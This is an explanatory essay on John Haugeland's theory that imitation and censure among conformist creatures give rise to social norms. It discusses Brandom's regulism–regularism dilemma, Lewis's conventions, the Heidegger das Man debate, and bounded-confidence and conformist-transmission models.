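# Conformism and Imitation as the Source of Social Norms

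## What is the account of conformism meant to explain?

Social norms are standards of behavior that members of a group hold one another to. Some are laws or written regulations, but many are unwritten. Suppose that people in a village say hello when they meet on the road. No bylaw requires this, and no parent has ever spelled out exactly when to do it. But a newcomer who walks past his neighbors in silence will learn within a week or so that he has done something wrong, because people look at him oddly and someone mentions it to his landlady.

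The villagers also buy their bread before nine, but nobody minds if a man buys his at noon. Greeting and early shopping may be equally common, so a visitor who only counted how often each happened could not tell them apart. Greeting differs because people are *supposed* to do it. A behavior can also be common even though people are not supposed to do it, as when most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit.

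In *Heidegger on Being a Person*, the American philosopher John Haugeland (1982) proposed how creatures with no language or stated rules could come to have things they are "supposed to" do. He used the term *conformism* for a built-in disposition to imitate neighbors and censure those who deviate. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as glass is disposed to break when something hits it, even if nothing ever does. Haugeland claimed that norms will form among creatures with this disposition.

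Haugeland illustrates the difference between the usual and the proper with tools. An ape may use a stick to get bananas, cleverly or clumsily, with or without success, but in his view it cannot *misuse* the stick, because the stick isn't for anything. A person who carves graffiti into a subway wall with a screwdriver does misuse the screwdriver, however fine the carving. Propriety is therefore separate from skill and results, and the account has to explain where it comes from.

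Haugeland tried to explain social norms with very few assumptions. A long-standing problem about rules blocks the easier explanation, that silence counts as wrong because the villagers all know an unwritten rule about greeting.

### The dilemma about unwritten norms

The problem comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Robert Brandom, who taught at Pittsburgh alongside Haugeland, set it out in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994) and gave its two sides the names now used for them. Brandom wanted to explain meaning through social practice, and he started from the idea of a social norm. *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, an essay critical of that chapter, defines a social norm as a rule that determines, implicitly or explicitly, whether an action is correct or incorrect. The dilemma concerns how a rule can do this implicitly.

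*Regulism* is Brandom's name for the view that all norms are explicit rules. On this view, an action is correct when it accords with a rule that somebody has put into words, or that people somehow carry in their heads in that form. Suppose a village has the rule "greet everyone you pass". Villagers must decide whether it covers a man on the far side of a wide road, or a woman who is deep in a telephone call. They can get these cases right or wrong, so applying the rule is itself something that people do correctly or incorrectly. If all norms are rules, there must be a second rule for applying the first, perhaps that a person counts as passed when she comes within ten paces. But villagers can misapply that rule too, for example by counting the wrong person's paces, so it needs a third. The series never ends, so nothing settles whether a villager who stayed silent was wrong.

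Nobody really goes through this series. At some point people stop asking and either greet or don't. This counts against regulism, because the villagers then go on correctly with no rule to guide them, and regulism cannot explain how. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, one that is shown in what people call obeying the rule and going against it from case to case. Immanuel Kant had noticed the regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and concluded that good judgment is a talent that people can practice but cannot learn from instructions. Both thought explicit rules useful, but only for creatures who can already do some things properly without them.

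The difficulty is worst for language. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), considered the idea that learning to speak is learning to obey the rules of a language. Such rules are sentences that a child would have to understand, so she would need a language in order to learn her first language. Anyone who hopes to explain speech by norms therefore needs norms that existed before speech, which is a large part of why Haugeland's creatures start out with no words.

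*Regularism* is the view that norms are simply regularities in what people do, or in what they are disposed to do. It avoids regulism's regress because it needs no explicit rules, but it leaves no room for mistakes. If the greeting norm is just the pattern of what villagers do, then the newcomer's silence is part of that pattern, and the accurate description becomes "villagers greet one another, except for the man who moved in last week". Similarly, when a planet departs from its predicted path, astronomers conclude that the prediction was wrong, not that the planet made a mistake. Moving from actual behavior to dispositions changes little, since a villager can be disposed to forget his manners when tired just as he is disposed to say hello.

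A regularist can answer that the norm is what *most* people do, and that a mistake is a departure from the majority. The newcomer does depart from the majority, but so does the man who buys bread at noon, and he did nothing wrong. Another worry, which Brandom pressed under the name of gerrymandering, is that any finite stretch of behavior fits many different regularities, so "what most people do" does not pick out one pattern.

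So explicit rules presuppose norms of some other kind, and bare regularities are not norms. The remaining idea is that a norm can be implicit in a practice because the people in it *treat* some performances as right and others as wrong. Brandom calls treating a performance as correct or incorrect a *normative attitude*. The villagers take up such an attitude, without saying so, when they give the newcomer odd looks. Their looks are also a *sanction*, a response that punishes or rewards behavior. Whether the newcomer really acted incorrectly depends on his *normative status*, which is what he is actually obliged or entitled to do. Attitude and status can differ, as when a teacher marks a correct answer wrong.

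Haugeland wrote twelve years before *Making It Explicit* and did not use this vocabulary, but his proposal addresses both sides of the dilemma. A creature that censures its neighbor is only reacting, without consulting a rule, so no regress starts. Deviation is also more than rare, because the creatures respond to it as something to stop. Haugeland called the resulting patterns norms, without qualification, and credited them with a "de facto normative force". *Proto-norm* is a more cautious word for a pattern of behavior that imitation and censure maintain before anyone states a rule, because it leaves open whether the pattern binds anyone. Brandom later denied that such attitudes and sanctions are enough to yield a status.

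David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) suggests a rival explanation of the greeting that needs neither rules nor censure. Lewis treated conventions as something like tacit agreements, which persist because each person does better by going along with what the others already do. Haugeland distinguished his norms from these conventions on the grounds that conformists do not calculate and the norms they keep up need not benefit them. He also claimed that a pattern resting on rational self-interest loses its normative force, though he gave no argument for this strong claim beyond the contrast itself. The claim shows that he wanted to explain both why people keep greeting one another and why they take offence when someone stays silent.

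### Haugeland's reading of Heidegger

Haugeland (1945–2010) worked mainly on the philosophy of mind. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh when the paper came out and later at the University of Chicago. Readers outside philosophy are most likely to know him for *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), where he nicknamed symbolic AI "good old-fashioned AI". The 1982 paper was twelve pages long and appeared in the journal *Noûs*. In its closing note, he credits years of collaboration with Hubert Dreyfus, the Berkeley philosopher who did much to introduce English-speaking readers to Heidegger, and thanks Brandom and others for comments.

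The paper is about how the German philosopher Martin Heidegger answers the question "What is a person?" in his main work, *Being and Time* (1927). Haugeland began with Aristotle, who described man as an animal that uses words, as one that takes part in a community, and as a featherless biped. The third description is true but unimportant. Later philosophers mostly built on the first, which they took to be about reason. Descartes held that people can talk because they can reason, and Hobbes tried to explain life under a commonwealth by showing that it is rational. On Haugeland's reading, Heidegger instead started from community and tried to derive the rest from it, including tools, language and self-criticism.

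If communal life is to explain reason and speech, a description of communal life must not already contain them. Haugeland tries to meet this condition with his account of conformism. The account assumes that creatures can react differently to different circumstances and have some power to change one another's dispositions more or less permanently, for example through reward and punishment, but it does not assume thought, reasoning or language.

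The nearest counterpart in Heidegger's text is *das Man*. The phrase makes a noun of the German pronoun *man*, the "one" in "one doesn't do that", and the standard English translation is "the they". Heidegger used it for the anonymous, public way of doing things from which people pick up, mostly without noticing, how to eat, dress and talk, and what to find shocking. Haugeland translated it as "the anyone" and defined it as all the norms of a conforming community, which together determine what it is to be a normal member.

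His interpretation is, as he said, "non-standard and rather free-wheeling". The wired-in disposition is his own reconstruction, and he tied it to Heidegger's text mainly through a footnote, which links conformism to what Heidegger calls falling and to a passage on people's concern about the distance between themselves and others. A specialist may well doubt that Heidegger held such a view. If he didn't, the paper is flawed as a commentary, but that doesn't affect whether imitation and censure could produce norms.

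### Norms and the aboutness of thought

Haugeland wanted the account to explain not only manners and screwdrivers but also *intentionality*. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987), an encyclopedia entry, defines the term as aboutness: a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. This technical sense has nothing special to do with intending. Some aboutness is plainly borrowed. A road sign, for example, is about the bend ahead because people use it that way. The hard question is what has *original* intentionality, meaning aboutness that is not borrowed from something else.

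Aboutness is connected with norms because whatever is about something can be wrong about it. A belief about icebergs may be false, and a speaker may apply the word "iceberg" to a cloud. Explaining aboutness therefore means explaining a kind of correctness, and a general account of correctness is a place to begin. In the 1982 paper, Haugeland treated words as a special sort of equipment, with proper uses just as hammers have. Equipment has its place through its relations to other equipment, as hammers are for nails and nails for boards, and he took the relation between a word and the thing it names to be another relation of this kind. His slogan was "All intentionality is instituted referral", where to *institute* something is to bring it into existence through what a community does.

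Eight years later he compared this idea with its competitors in "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), which presents theories of intentionality as positions on a baseball field. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, goes through the bases with quotations from the original. First base belongs to the neo-Cartesians, among them Jerry Fodor, Hartry Field and Zenon Pylyshyn, who locate original intentionality in the mind. These philosophers think thoughts differ from sentences on a page because thoughts interact within the system that has them, one leading to another in ways that fit what they mean, without needing a reader.

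Neo-behaviorists such as W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett ask when it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and desires, and are suspicious of any further fact about what is going on inside it. The persistent problem is that systems meet this standard too easily. We can correctly predict that a mousetrap will snap by saying that it wants to kill a mouse, believes that snapping will do it, and believes that a mouse is now in reach.

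The neo-pragmatists are on third base, where Veit places Heidegger, Sellars, Brandom and Haugeland himself. They claim, in the survey's words, that original intentionality is a social institution "engendered and maintained by communal conformism". *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* quotes a companion passage in which Haugeland compares the bearers of content, including thoughts, to ritual objects, customary performances and tools. A wedding ring, for example, gets its meaning from its place in what people do, and a chemist could not tell from the metal that its owner is married. The neo-pragmatists hold that the sentence "it is raining" and the thought that it is raining get their meaning in the same way.

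The survey openly acknowledges that the position, as Veit reports, denies original intentionality to animals, to robots that belong to no society, and to people who grew up in isolation. Second base counts even mousetraps as having intentionality, while third base excludes a dog that is looking for its ball. Veit has a reason to find fault with all three bases, since he argues that nothing has content at all, but the exclusion is Haugeland's own statement of his view, and most readers will find it hard to accept.

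Another complaint is that third base is circular. In *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne state the complaint as follows: taking part in social practices requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content. Content would then have to exist before the practices that are supposed to produce it. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) apply the objection to conformism, asking how human beings acquired a mechanism of social conformism if all intentionality comes from practices that involve language. Hutto and Satne propose that animals have a simpler directedness toward the world, one without content, and that social practices build on it.

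The charge has less force against the 1982 paper than it may have against others on third base, because Haugeland put conformism before language and counted language among its products. He could reject the first of the three steps and say that his creatures need only react and copy. But copying may not be so simple, because to imitate a neighbor is to do the same thing in like circumstances, and a creature has to sort actions and circumstances somehow before anything counts as the same. Haugeland assumed, without argument, that a capacity for differential reaction was enough for this sorting, and he did not say how such a disposition might have evolved. He asked the reader to imagine creatures that have it by nature.

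## How do imitation and censure turn behavior into norms?

Haugeland's argument in the *Noûs* paper starts from an imagined community whose members are versatile, interactive and conformist, and he specifies almost nothing else about them. Their conformism combines imitation, the simpler part, with what he called *censoriousness*, a tendency to make neighbors act alike and to suppress variation. Birds that copied one another's songs but tolerated birds that sang differently would imitate without being conformist.

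The creatures need some kind of perception to act on this disposition, since a creature that cannot tell a raised paw from a lowered one can neither copy the gesture nor object to its absence. The changes they make to one another's dispositions also have to last. If a bite stopped an offender only for the moment, he would do the same thing again the next morning, however often he had been bitten.

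None of this requires thought, reasoning or language. A creature that bites its neighbor for failing to raise a paw has two dispositions that go together, one to raise its own paw when another creature comes near and one to bite any creature that doesn't. It does not judge that the neighbor has done wrong or want a uniform community. Haugeland described the general pair as a disposition to do A in circumstances C and a disposition to censure failures to do A in C. A creature can have either disposition without the other, like a smoker who scolds his children for smoking, and it can even censure its own failures.

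### How dispositions gather into norms

Suppose the creatures differ at first in when they raise a paw. Some do it when a stranger is twenty paces away, some at two paces, and some not at all. A youngster who grows up among creatures that do it at ten paces will roughly copy them. If she waits until the stranger is two paces away, her neighbors bite her, and next time she raises her paw sooner. Imitation and censure both move her toward what those around her already do, and she has the same effect on them. Haugeland described the result as a systematic peer pressure, which one can picture as a mutual attraction among the creatures' dispositions.

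Haugeland compared this attraction to herding. Cattle tend to stay near other cattle, and this tendency alone produces herds, with empty grass between them and a few strays. Other factors, including chance, determine how many herds there are, how large they are and where they graze. In the same way, Haugeland claimed, conformism guarantees only that there will be norms. Their number, strictness and content depend on other things, so creatures in one valley may greet at ten paces and those in the next at four just because of an accident long ago. A strict norm is a tighter cluster of behavior than a lax one. For example, a norm of greeting at ten paces is strict if the creatures bite anyone who greets earlier than eleven paces or later than nine.

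The clusters lie in what he called the "space" of feasible behavior, meaning everything the creatures could be disposed to do. They differ from herds of cattle in two ways. A cow stands in one herd at a time, but each creature has many dispositions, such as one in the greeting cluster and another in the feeding cluster. Also, the grass between two herds is empty because the cattle have gone elsewhere, and a cow that wanders into it may come to no harm, whereas a creature that departs from a norm gets bitten until it returns.

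A herd outlasts its original cows because calves replace them one at a time. Norms persist in a similar way, as young conformists take over their elders' dispositions and grow up to censure the next generation. No creature has to remember how a norm began or what it was once good for. Haugeland therefore called norms "emergent", with an identity over and above that of the individual dispositions that make them up.

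Haugeland offered the herds as an analogy and did not prove that dispositions would behave the same way. If every creature influenced every other equally, for instance, their dispositions might form one large cluster instead of several. Formal models are needed to determine whether such a community would stabilize at all.

A cluster of similar dispositions is not necessarily a norm. The creatures may all fall asleep at dusk because their bodies work that way, without attacking one that stays awake. Haugeland used "norm" only for clusters that censoriousness produces and maintains. The creatures attack departures from such a cluster and leave compliance alone, so the cluster serves as a standard in their dealings with one another. An out-of-step act is, in his words, "not just atypical, but abnormal and unacceptable". This is why the villagers' greeting is a norm and their early shopping isn't,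 although both are equally common.

Haugeland called the resulting force "de facto". It consists in what the creatures actually do to deviants, and he did not claim that a deviant deserves this treatment or that the community would be worse off if the norm disappeared. But he immediately went on to call deviant behavior "improper", and Brandom objects to this step.

### The contrast with Lewis's conventions

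Lewis's *Convention* also tried to explain how a shared pattern can exist without an agreement. Bertrand Russell had joked that we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis started instead from *coordination problems*, situations in which people have several ways of fitting their actions together to everyone's benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and don't care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has good reason to go there again, because each expects to find the other there.

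Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation that meets several conditions. Everyone follows the regularity and expects everyone else to. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each prefers that everyone follow the regularity if at least all but one do. There is also an incompatible alternative, as driving on the left is to driving on the right, that each would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. Finally, these conditions are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

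Lewis's conventions persist because nobody gains by leaving them. When everyone else drives on the right, a driver who tries the left is likely to crash. Haugeland's conformists don't calculate in this way, and they might keep up a greeting all winter even though it takes time and makes them colder. Lewis also assumes that people have preferences, expectations and knowledge about one another's knowledge. Haugeland's account can't assume these because it has to start without thought.

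The philosopher Tyler Burge thought Lewis demanded too much even of human beings. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak by convention, although none of them knows of an alternative. Conformists fit this case easily because they can suppress alternatives without knowing of them.

The two accounts also differ about what happens when a pattern changes. If a driver of the kind Lewis described learns that everybody else will switch to the left tomorrow, he will switch tomorrow too. Haugeland's creatures cannot learn of a change in advance, so each continues in the old way, and bites those that don't, until copying and bites have changed its dispositions. These creatures also need neighbors to copy or censure, and a solitary one would at first have only habits. By contrast, *Convention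 for One Thought* (2026), which treats Lewis's framework as the received view, extends it to single individuals, whose past and future selves can have conventions among themselves. Lewis had briefly considered the idea, but he seems to have thought such cases unusual and not literally conventions.

Haugeland's harshest claim was that conventions "forfeit the normative force of norms" insofar as they depend on rational self-interest. Lewis had anticipated something like this, arguing that once a convention prevails, each person can see that others expect and want him to conform, and that conforming also serves his own preferences. Other things being equal, a person ought to do what serves both his own preferences and other people's. Those who see him deviate will tend to punish, reproach or distrust him, since he is acting against his own preferences as well as theirs. Lewis concluded that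 conventions tend to become norms.

Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough to make normativity part of what a convention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that rational agents could satisfy all of Lewis's definition without ever enforcing the pattern or regarding it as a norm. Guala (2013), in *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, goes further, calling Lewis conventions "intrinsically non-normative" and arguing from empirical data that they miss an important aspect of real ones. Both criticisms support Haugeland's view that self-interest alone does not supply the normative part. But they don't support the word "forfeit", because self-interest and censure can sustain the same pattern. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks both a collision and the fury of other drivers.

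Another of Gilbert's examples is harder for both accounts. In some social circles people are supposed to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, though few still do. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because hardly anyone conforms. Haugeland can say more, since his creatures' disposition to censure is separate from their disposition to act, and hosts who never write notes may still frown when they don't receive one. But children learn by imitation as well as by being censured, and those who never see anyone write a note will probably not start writing them, so on his account the custom should be dying out.

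### How norms sort things into kinds

Strictly speaking, conformism makes dispositions alike rather than individual acts. A disposition connects a circumstance with a behavior, so norms have what Haugeland called an "if-then" structure: *if* another creature comes near, *then* raise a paw. To maintain such a norm, the creatures must respond in the same way to all the cases that fall under the "if" and differently to the others. Suppose they bite a neighbor who ignores an approaching adult but leave her alone when she ignores an infant. Their biting then divides approaching creatures into two kinds, even though none of them could say what the kinds are. In Haugeland's terms, "the anyone", his name for the community's whole body of norms, *institutes* the sorts of things that its norms involve.

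His main example is a game of chess whose rules nobody has ever codified. The game exists only as "how one acts" in chess-playing circumstances. Players may move the king only to a neighboring square. When a novice moves her king two squares forward, an onlooker slaps her hand and puts the piece back. Later she moves a rook two squares, and nobody objects. To respond this way reliably, the onlookers must be able to tell the king from the rook, one square from two, and a move from an accidental nudge. They need only react differently in each case, and they need no word for the king. After enough slaps, the novice reacts differently too, and she soon starts slapping the hands of other players who make wrong moves.

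The king also figures in other norms. It starts on a particular square, a player must protect it whenever an opponent attacks it, it may not cross a threatened square, and it can castle with a rook under certain conditions. These norms make sense only together. If the community changed how far the king may move, it would also change which attacks the king can escape and therefore how players must protect it. Haugeland called a sort involved in many interrelated norms a *role*.

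On this account, a chess piece is the king because of how the players treat it, whatever it is made of or looks like. If the piece goes missing, a salt shaker can serve as the king for that game, as long as the players move, attack and protect it as they would a king. The norms in this example settle which moves are permissible, so a player can play badly, and even lose every game, without breaking any of them.

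The norms that make up the anyone are therefore more closely connected than a scatter of herds. One herd can wander off without much effect on the others, but norms rely on shared categories, so when a community loses one norm, several others may no longer apply.

### Tools and their proper uses

Haugeland treated tools in the same way as chess pieces. Hammers, nails, boards, drills, screws and glue each get their role in carpentry from their relations to the others. A steel rod with a flattened tip is a screwdriver because of how carpenters use it with screws, and a community without screws could own an identical rod that was for something else. Carving graffiti with a screwdriver is a misuse because it has no place among these relations, but a clumsy carpenter who strips the head of a screw is still using the screwdriver properly.

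On Haugeland's account, an ape cannot misuse a stick because its community has given sticks no role. He thought that this, rather than cleverness or effectiveness, was the main difference between how people use tools and how apes use sticks or ants use aphids.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that apes do not both imitate one another and punish those who act differently, which observation can test. If a troop copied one way of getting bananas with a stick and attacked any member that tried another, then by Haugeland's own reasoning the stick would have acquired a proper use, and a young ape could misuse it. Nothing about sticks or the intelligence of apes rules this out.

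Haugeland moved from carpentry to equipment in general. A pen belongs with ink and paper, these belong with a table and a lamp, and the lamp belongs with a room. He identified the everyday world with the whole network of these relations, which includes practically everything people ordinarily work with except other people. He summed this up in the slogan "All constitution is institution". He meant "world" as in the business world or the world of sports, so the slogan does not imply that a community could bring the stars into existence by agreeing about them. He counted electrons and galaxies as real things that exist independently of anyone's norms.

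### Units of accountability

Censure can maintain norms only if its target changes its behavior in response. A screwdriver can perform badly, but censuring it won't improve it. Haugeland asked what makes something a single target of censure. The answer seems obvious for creatures with one body each, so he imagined a community whose members are beehives.

Each bee in this community is an organ of her hive, much as a finger is part of a person, and the hives imitate and censure one another. If one bee visits a forbidden flower, it isn't clear why this should count as something the hive did, and not only the bee. Haugeland then added a physiological fact, that stinging any one bee tends to suppress whatever the bees of her hive have recently and conspicuously been doing. Neighboring hives can now keep bees away from forbidden flowers by stinging any of the culprit's sisters, even if the culprit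 herself feels nothing. The behavior belongs to the hive because the hive as a whole is punished and changes what it does.

He compared this to spanking a child who has stolen with its fingers or blasphemed with its mouth. Nobody complains that the parent has punished the wrong part of the body. The child and the hive are each a *unit of accountability*, something that others censure for its behavior and that changes its behavior as a result. If a sting changed only the bee that received it, the unit of accountability would be the individual bee rather than the hive.

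What a unit is accountable for depends on the norms around it. If a community has lasting debts, the creature that borrowed grain in spring must be the same one its neighbors censure in autumn for not repaying it. Many norms also sort a community's members into roles. A sergeant is supposed to salute a captain, and a priest is not supposed to have love affairs, although other bachelors may. Unlike a chess piece in the role of king, people are accountable for how they fill their roles. One person usually has several roles, whose demands can conflict, and Haugeland based his 1982 remarks about self-criticism and owning one's roles on these conflicts.

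He concluded that people are "primordial institutions". They are institutions because a member of the community is, in his view, a pattern of normal dispositions and social roles, both shaped by norms. They are primordial because without anyone to hold accountable there would be no censure, and so no norms or institutions of any kind. This seems circular, since norms need accountable units and those units are themselves products of norms. The example of the hives suggests a way out. Stinging one bee quiets her sisters even if the hives have no norms yet, so biology can supply the first units, and norms can then add ranks, debts and offices.

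The definition could also cover units that Haugeland did not have in mind. He mentioned General Motors as an ordinary institution and contrasted it with people. But a fine on a company can change what its employees do the next year, and in that respect the company looks like a unit of accountability too.

### The dispute over das Man

Heidegger used the word *Dasein* for the kind of being that we ourselves are. Haugeland took it to mean the anyone (*das Man*) together with everything it institutes, a vast pattern that includes chemistry, Christmas and Cincinnati. He thought the many readers who treat Dasein as another word for a person were mistaken. In his view, individual people are "cases" of Dasein, related to it as baseball games are to baseball. This interpretation makes *das Man* central to *Being and Time*, and scholars disagree about whether it should be.

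Heidegger's text is partly to blame. He wrote that das Man is an *existentiale*, a structural feature of human existence as such, and that it belongs to Dasein's "positive constitution". But he also wrote that it keeps watch over everything exceptional and quietly suppresses it, and that it relieves people of the burden of their own existence. These descriptions make das Man seem both indispensable and like something a person ought to escape.

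Dreyfus emphasized that das Man is indispensable. He took it to be the source of all intelligibility and the point where explanations end. If someone keeps asking why one eats peas with a fork, the final answer is that this is what one does. On this interpretation, nobody could leave das Man behind, because nothing would then make sense to them. Haugeland's 1982 paper belongs on the same side. Kraatz (2014) notes this in a review of *Dasein Disclosed*, the posthumous collection of Haugeland's writings on Heidegger, when comparing the paper's slogan about constitution with Dreyfus's later statement that all significance is the product of das Man.

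The American philosopher Frederick Olafson disagreed. He thought that Heidegger was criticizing modern mass society, much as Søren Kierkegaard had attacked "the public" in the nineteenth century, and that a person can overcome das Man in rare moments of authenticity. Olafson and Dreyfus argued about this for almost a decade, according to Gerhard Thonhauser's introduction to Schmid and Thonhauser's *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity* (2017). The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas also thought Heidegger was criticizing mass society, but he did not share Olafson's sympathy for the account, which he considered an expression of contempt for liberal democratic society.

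Christensen (2013), in *The Problem of das Man*, points out that each interpretation leaves some of the text unexplained. Heidegger calls das Man part of our positive constitution, which he should not have done if it is only a corruption of social life, and he speaks of it harshly, which he had no reason to do if it is only the condition of shared meaning. Christensen looks for a solution in the work of the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that people need one another to live as human beings but are also wary of one another because they know their interests may conflict. On this view, social life always tends to inhibit the individuals it makes possible, so a description of its basic structure will include its faults.

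Haugeland's mechanism suggests a similar but much cruder connection. By censuring deviation, the creatures make screwdrivers and chess kings possible and also suppress whatever is unusual. Heidegger therefore need not have been talking about two different things. This is a reason to think the idea is useful, but it doesn't show that Heidegger had it. According to a review of *Dasein Disclosed*, the claim about conformists "goes beyond what Heidegger actually says", though it fits his view that communities share a sense of the right and wrong ways to do things.

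Other scholars reject the social interpretation at least in part. Keller and Weberman, in *Heidegger and the source(s) of intelligibility*, call readings like Dreyfus's "partly right and partly wrong" because they correct an overly individualist Heidegger but treat everyday practice as the ultimate explanation of how the world makes sense. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that for Heidegger being oneself often means being opposed to one's social role. Moran (2018), in a review of *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity*, takes this to show that Heidegger was no conventionalist, contrary to Dreyfus, Brandom and Haugeland. Moran also cites Heidegger's warning in the *Letter on Humanism* that his account of das Man was not meant as a contribution to sociology. Haugeland later moved away from his early reading, and Kraatz quotes him calling it a "grievous mistake" to have supposed that social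 normativity is the essence of Dasein.

The case against the 1982 paper as a commentary on Heidegger is therefore fairly strong, but researchers can test the paper's claims about imitation, censure and learning without settling what Heidegger meant. A programmer can give simulated creatures the disposition Haugeland described and see whether their behavior clusters, and a psychologist can check whether three-year-olds object when a puppet plays a game the wrong way.

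In Schmid and Thonhauser, Thonhauser remarks that the matter at hand may have standards of its own, which can challenge what a community finds acceptable. This is a difficulty for conformism whether or not Heidegger saw it. For example, a chair may collapse even if its joints are cut in a way that a guild of carpenters unanimously approves and enforces by censuring every apprentice who cuts them differently.

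## Would such creatures settle into stable patterns of behavior?

Haugeland claimed that conformists would form distinct, lasting clusters of behavior, but apart from comparing them to herds, he gave no model of how this would happen. Researchers in other fields have modeled how opinions spread, how people pick up customs, and why anyone takes the trouble to punish. They were not testing Haugeland's claim, so any conclusion about his creatures is an inference from their results. Most of the models treat imitation and censure separately, which helps to show what each contributes.

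### Clusters from imitation alone

Imitation can easily produce too much agreement. In the classical model of opinion formation, each person repeatedly replaces his opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including his own. If everybody gives at least a little weight to everybody else, they always end up agreeing. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, finding that so many models ended in universal agreement, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the opposing camps found in real communities. Creatures that averaged this way would all end up greeting each other the same way.

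Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, obtained several clusters by limiting how far influence extends. Each agent in their model has a position between 0 and 1. At every step it moves to the average of all the positions that lie within a certain distance of its own, counting its own, and it ignores the rest. In symbols, agent i's next position is

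x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over all agents j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

where ε is the agent's reach. The model's name is *bounded confidence*, because agents put no confidence in opinions too far from theirs.

Suppose a creature's position is the distance at which it raises its paw to a stranger, from 0 for touching to 1 for twenty paces. Five creatures start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and each has a reach of 0.25. The first three are within reach only of one another, so they move to their average, 0.2. The other two move to 0.75. The two groups are now 0.55 apart, which is beyond their reach, so nobody moves again. The community is left with two ways of greeting, one at four paces and one at fifteen.

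Now suppose the reach is 0.55. The creature at 0.1 cannot reach the two at the far end, so it moves to 0.2 as before. But the creature at 0.3 can reach all the others and moves to 0.42, and the remaining three move to 0.325, 0.5 and 0.6. No two creatures are now more than 0.4 apart, so at the second step they all move to the same place, about 0.41. They greet at roughly eight paces from then on.

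Larger groups behave similarly, although the outcome depends on the gaps between agents as well as the reach. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 simulated agents at random positions. With a reach of 0.01, the agents ended up at 38 separate positions. With a reach of 0.15 they formed two camps, and with 0.25 they all agreed. The five creatures above stayed divided at a reach of 0.25 because nobody stood between the two groups.

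Clusters can form even without an initial gap. When the simulated agents started at evenly spaced positions with a reach of 0.2, those at the two ends moved inward because they had neighbors on only one side. They bunched up with the agents they met, and each bunch pulled in agents from the thinner middle until a gap opened there. Hegselmann and Krause also proved that, whatever the starting positions, the agents stop moving after finitely many steps, and that two agents who lose touch never regain it. Haugeland needed a result like this because he claimed that clusters would form and last without anyone planning them.

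The model is difficult to apply to a censorious creature. It concerns rival ways of doing the same thing, while most of a community's norms stay separate because they govern different circumstances, such as greeting and feeding. More seriously, an agent in the model ignores anyone whose behavior is very different from its own, while a censorious creature bites those neighbors. Creatures that greet at four paces would be unlikely to tolerate others greeting at fifteen. Rival norms could probably survive only among creatures that seldom meet, such as those living in separate valleys. The classical model already allows for this, since groups that give each other's opinions no weight can each reach their own agreement.

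A creature that conforms by averaging can also end up behaving like nobody else. If half the creatures greet at two paces and half at eighteen, a newcomer who averages them all will greet at ten. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, instead defined conformity as a preference for clusters of common behavior. Under many conditions, their model fitted data on human decisions better than averaging models did, and in simulations it often moved populations toward the ends of a scale faster. Their definition is closer to Haugeland's description, in which creatures copy their neighbors rather than calculate a mean.

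### Copying the majority

Some behaviors, such as raising a paw, are either done or not done. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modeled such cases in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and Henrich and Boyd developed the model further in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). They use *conformist transmission* to mean a tendency to adopt the most common behavior with a probability higher than its share of the population.

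Suppose that each youngster watches three randomly chosen adults, and that two of them raise a paw while the third doesn't. A plain copier picks one of the three at random and therefore raises its paw with probability 2/3. A conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity and runs from 0 to 1. At D = 1 it always sides with the majority. If p is the share of adults who raise a paw, averaging over all the trios that a youngster might see gives the share in the next generation:

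p' = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1)

The factor (2p−1) is positive when more than half raise a paw in greeting and negative when fewer do, so the larger group grows. If D is 0.3, a share of 0.60 rises to 0.614 after one generation and exceeds 0.90 after thirteen, while a community that happened to start at 0.40 would drift toward nobody greeting. With D = 0, the share stays where it started. This fits Haugeland's claim that accidents can settle what a norm requires, since a small initial majority decides the result.

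The same thing happens when there are more than two options. According to *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, when conformists each watch three others, the population keeps only the behavior that was most common at the start, or several if they tied. Conformist copying within one well-mixed community therefore tends to produce one way of doing each thing.

Plain copying also fails to keep neighboring communities different. Henrich and Boyd imagine two cultures with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each culture, 95 percent of members copy their own people and 5 percent copy the other culture. The difference shrinks every generation until none is left. Conformists resist this mixing because they give less weight to ideas that are rare around them.

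Real communities do keep their differences. The Nuer and the Dinka of southern Sudan lived in similar country with the same technology, but the Dinka often ate beef while the Nuer rarely slaughtered a cow. The Nuer began conquering Dinka land after 1820. More than a hundred years later, according to Henrich and Boyd, no Nuer had become Dinka, although many conquered Dinka had taken up Nuer practices. The case is evidence against explaining the differences by plain copying or by the land itself. It does not show whether conformist copying or punishment preserved them, and Henrich and Boyd think the two may work together.

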